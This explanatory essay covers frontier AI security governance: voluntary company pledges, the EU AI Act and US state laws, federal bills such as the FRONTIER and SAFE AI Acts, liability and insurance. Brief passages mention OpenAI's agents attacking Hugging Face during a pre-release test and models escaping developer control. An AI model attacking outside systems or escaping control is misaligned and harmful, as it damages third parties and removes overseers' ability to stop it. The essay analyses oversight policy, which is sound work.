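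With industry certification, a consortium of developers and outside experts would write the standard, and accredited auditors would check whether developers meet it. The consortium could withdraw a certificate and publish the reason. Membership would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out. The consortium would also have neither the legal power to fine that backs the electricity industry's rules nor the control that card companies have over a service shops need.

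Under voluntary collaboration, the government would offer help and each developer would decide whether to take it. Developers would have no common standard to meet and would face no penalty for ignoring advice.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI could become. If a catastrophe is possible, they see a case for government-led rules. The options can also be adopted one after another. The budget office could start setting purchase conditions without waiting for Congress, and the first inspections would help lawmakers learn which requirements were practical.

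### What have voluntary promises achieved?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and guard unreleased model weights against insiders, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about 52 per cent across all the promises but only 17 per cent for protecting weights, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reason to keep its defences secret, but the public had no way to tell.

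A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is an example of the race problem, because the promise became hardest to keep when rivals were close.

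Yet Anthropic slowed down later that year without being required to. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in November the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Companies can restrain themselves voluntarily, but neither rivals nor the public can count on them to do so.

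The accord that six technology leaders signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mostly on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies have agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the year, which will be easy to check. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge, because the accord gives nobody the legal power to penalise a company that ignores its auditor.

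The government's separate scheme for testing models before release has a similar weakness. CBS News pointed out that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. In their letter, published by member group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups accepted that voluntary disclosure had made progress but objected that it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow".

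### What the law already requires

Four laws contain security or auditing duties for frontier developers.

| Law | Start | Main duty for security | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Up to $1 million per violation |
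| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A similar plan, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Outside checks that large developers comply with the law | Civil penalties for large developers |

The European Union's duty is the strongest of the four on paper. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. According to the code's text, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, signatories promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. Each signatory must list the attackers its security should stop, and the list must include criminals and insiders. The code does not set one security level, such as SL4, for everyone.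 A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that its security is adequate.

California's law requires less. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and the state can punish it for breaking its own plan. A company with a modest plan can therefore comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The law also treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign state copied a model, the developer might not have to report it under that heading.

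A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million for one breach under European law and $1 million for one violation under California law. A $1 million fine may matter to a small company, but it would hardly influence one that spends billions of dollars on training.

California may soon go further. In November a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also wanted officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

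The panel also proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, and this advice may matter more. A METR employee had told the state Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so a good method of choosing auditors could spread.

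China relies more on state approval. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion. Officials can order a company to stop a service. But these rules deal largely with a model's output, including political content, and a company could comply with them while protecting its model weights poorly.

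### Federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on frontier AI had appeared in Congress by 4 December 2026. Lawmakers, Anthropic and others had circulated further plans.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developers write their own plans, with no binding federal safety standards | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department |
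| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers publish their own safety plans | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
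| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | NIST | Independent auditors, before release | No release without a successful audit |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not specified |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, started in June with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. That draft already required large developers to explain how they protected unpublished weights, and verifiers would have checked the developers twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

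The July version shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that this version also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, which a large company would be much more likely to notice than a single fine of $1 million.

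The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power to suspend internal use is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any public release.

Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar for government action. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Poor protection of the weights would apparently not be enough by itself, so a regulator that discovered it might have to wait to act until the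 danger was more immediate.

Amodei's outline of 30 November is stricter than the draft bill in some respects. It includes independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would give testers time to examine the model while the developer could still change its plans.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her framework on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She wants NIST to write measurable standards and update them regularly. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that an independent audit would then have to confirm that a model met those standards before its release. The audit would catch some dangers to customers, but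 it would come too late to prevent the model from being stolen during training.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) follows the model of nuclear and biological safety. It would give agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the protection each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers and check whether models still in development were safe from theft and misuse.

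A hazard scale would give a small developer the same clear instructions as a large one. But a known virus usually stays at the same biosafety level, whereas a model can become more dangerous when someone retrains it or gives it better tools, so officials would have to repeat the tests after important changes. The six-month deadline also looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, warned that such plans depend on tests and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to create.

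Embedded examiners can notice things that a yearly audit would miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines a company with a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners, who would notice if an evaluation that used to take six weeks took two. Twelve such companies would need up to 144 examiners. If each cost $250,000 a year, 144 examiners would cost $36 million a year, more than three times CAISI's current budget. Examiners who spend years in one company may also become too friendly with its staff, so the government would need to rotate them.

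### Can any of this become law?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but none of the bills had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends in January will have to start again. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, although it was still a draft.

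The Democrats' new majorities are large, but not large enough for them to act alone. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

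Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but expects a veto to be hard to override. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Narrower measures have better prospects, such as whistleblower protections, incident reporting and a requirement that developers secure their model weights against theft before training more powerful models. Congress could also attach these measures to a larger bill that the president needs to sign.

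Supporters could still disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. The three main bills leave stronger state laws in place. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. But if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal regulator was ready, developers might have fewer duties than they have now.

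The SAFE AI Act shows the danger of delay. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, its routine standards and inspections would mostly begin in December 2028. A sensible compromise would leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were working.

### Could liability do the job instead?

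Lawmakers could let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. A developer that knows its systems well could then look for the cheapest way to prevent accidents, without waiting for a regulator's instructions. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue when AI agents hack into their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

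Liability suits accidents with AI agents fairly well. There is usually a victim who can describe the damage, and logs may make it possible to identify the model that caused it. Liability is much harder to apply to the theft of weights. Suppose a foreign agency steals a model, and two years later a criminal group uses a copy to attack a hospital. The hospital would have to discover which model the group used, prove that the copy came from the theft, and persuade a court that the developer should pay for someone else's crime.

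Liability also gives too little incentive to prevent the largest losses, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $50 million a year to remove a risk that society should be willing to spend $1 billion a year to remove. A gap like this appears whenever the possible harm is much more than the company is worth.

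Insurance can help by making the developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer might inspect a developer's defences and charge less if the developer used multifactor authentication or isolated its test environments. Insurers already do this in ordinary cyber insurance, where they have many customers and a history of claims.

Frontier AI is hard to insure because there are few developers to share very large losses, and those losses may not be independent. If ten developers together paid $1.5 billion a year in premiums, an insurer would need about 67 years to collect enough for one $100 billion claim. If each developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a loss that large, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance of a claim in the first ten years. Several claims could also arrive together if the developers shared a cloud provider or a software flaw.

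Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. A developer could therefore be insured against theft by ordinary criminals but not against some state-backed attacks, which are the greatest threat to it.

A government could pay for losses above a certain amount, as Congress did for terrorism after 2001. That would make private insurance easier to sell, but it would shift the worst losses to taxpayers and weaken developers' reason to prevent them. The government would then still need to set security conditions, so insurance would support regulation more than replace it.

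Compliance with those conditions should not automatically protect a company from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* opposes any such immunity. Developers understandably want to know that obeying the rules is enough. But a court could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care without treating it as a complete defence. A developer that knew about a danger the rules had missed would still have a reason to deal with it.

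### How long should the duties last?

The lapse of the federal chemical security programme is a good reason not to put an expiry date on the power to inspect developers. But detailed technical requirements should have one. A rule about how to isolate an AI agent may be useless after two years, and an expiry date would force officials to review it.

Urgent rules and ordinary ones could have different time limits. In the scenario that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, the regulator updates its minimum standards after new test results, and developers have 60 days to revise their plans. That speed would help after an escape or a theft, but it leaves smaller companies and outside experts little time to point out mistakes. An urgent rule could expire after a year unless the regulator had consulted the public and confirmed it by then.

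An emergency halt needs a shorter limit. The regulator might have to give its reasons within a few days and go to court to extend the halt beyond a month. Otherwise a temporary order could become a permanent ban without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous.

Some duties can end automatically. Under the European code of practice, signatories no longer have to guard a model's weights once they publish or securely delete them. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, the duty to guard a closed model's weights could end within a year of its release.

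The comparison has to cover the dangerous abilities, though, because a public model might be better at most tasks and still contain much less knowledge about viruses. The older closed model would then still need protection. So would the developer's newest models and research ideas that could help a thief build a better model.

Three developments would be good reasons to extend the duties to smaller firms:

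- Testers find a dangerous ability in a model from a company that the rules do not cover.
- Incident reports show that state attackers have moved from the largest developers to weaker ones.
- Secure data centres or special chips become cheap enough for a small company to use.

The last of these would also help answer the objection that security rules protect large companies from competition. A requirement that would have ruined a small developer in 2026 might be an ordinary business expense by 2030.

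Regulators should be slow to relax a rule. A few years without a known theft would be weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary, since victims may not have noticed a theft. Unannounced tests would give better evidence. If government red teams repeatedly failed to steal a model even with one protection switched off, the regulator could consider no longer requiring that protection. It could start with one developer and test again before changing the rule for everyone else.
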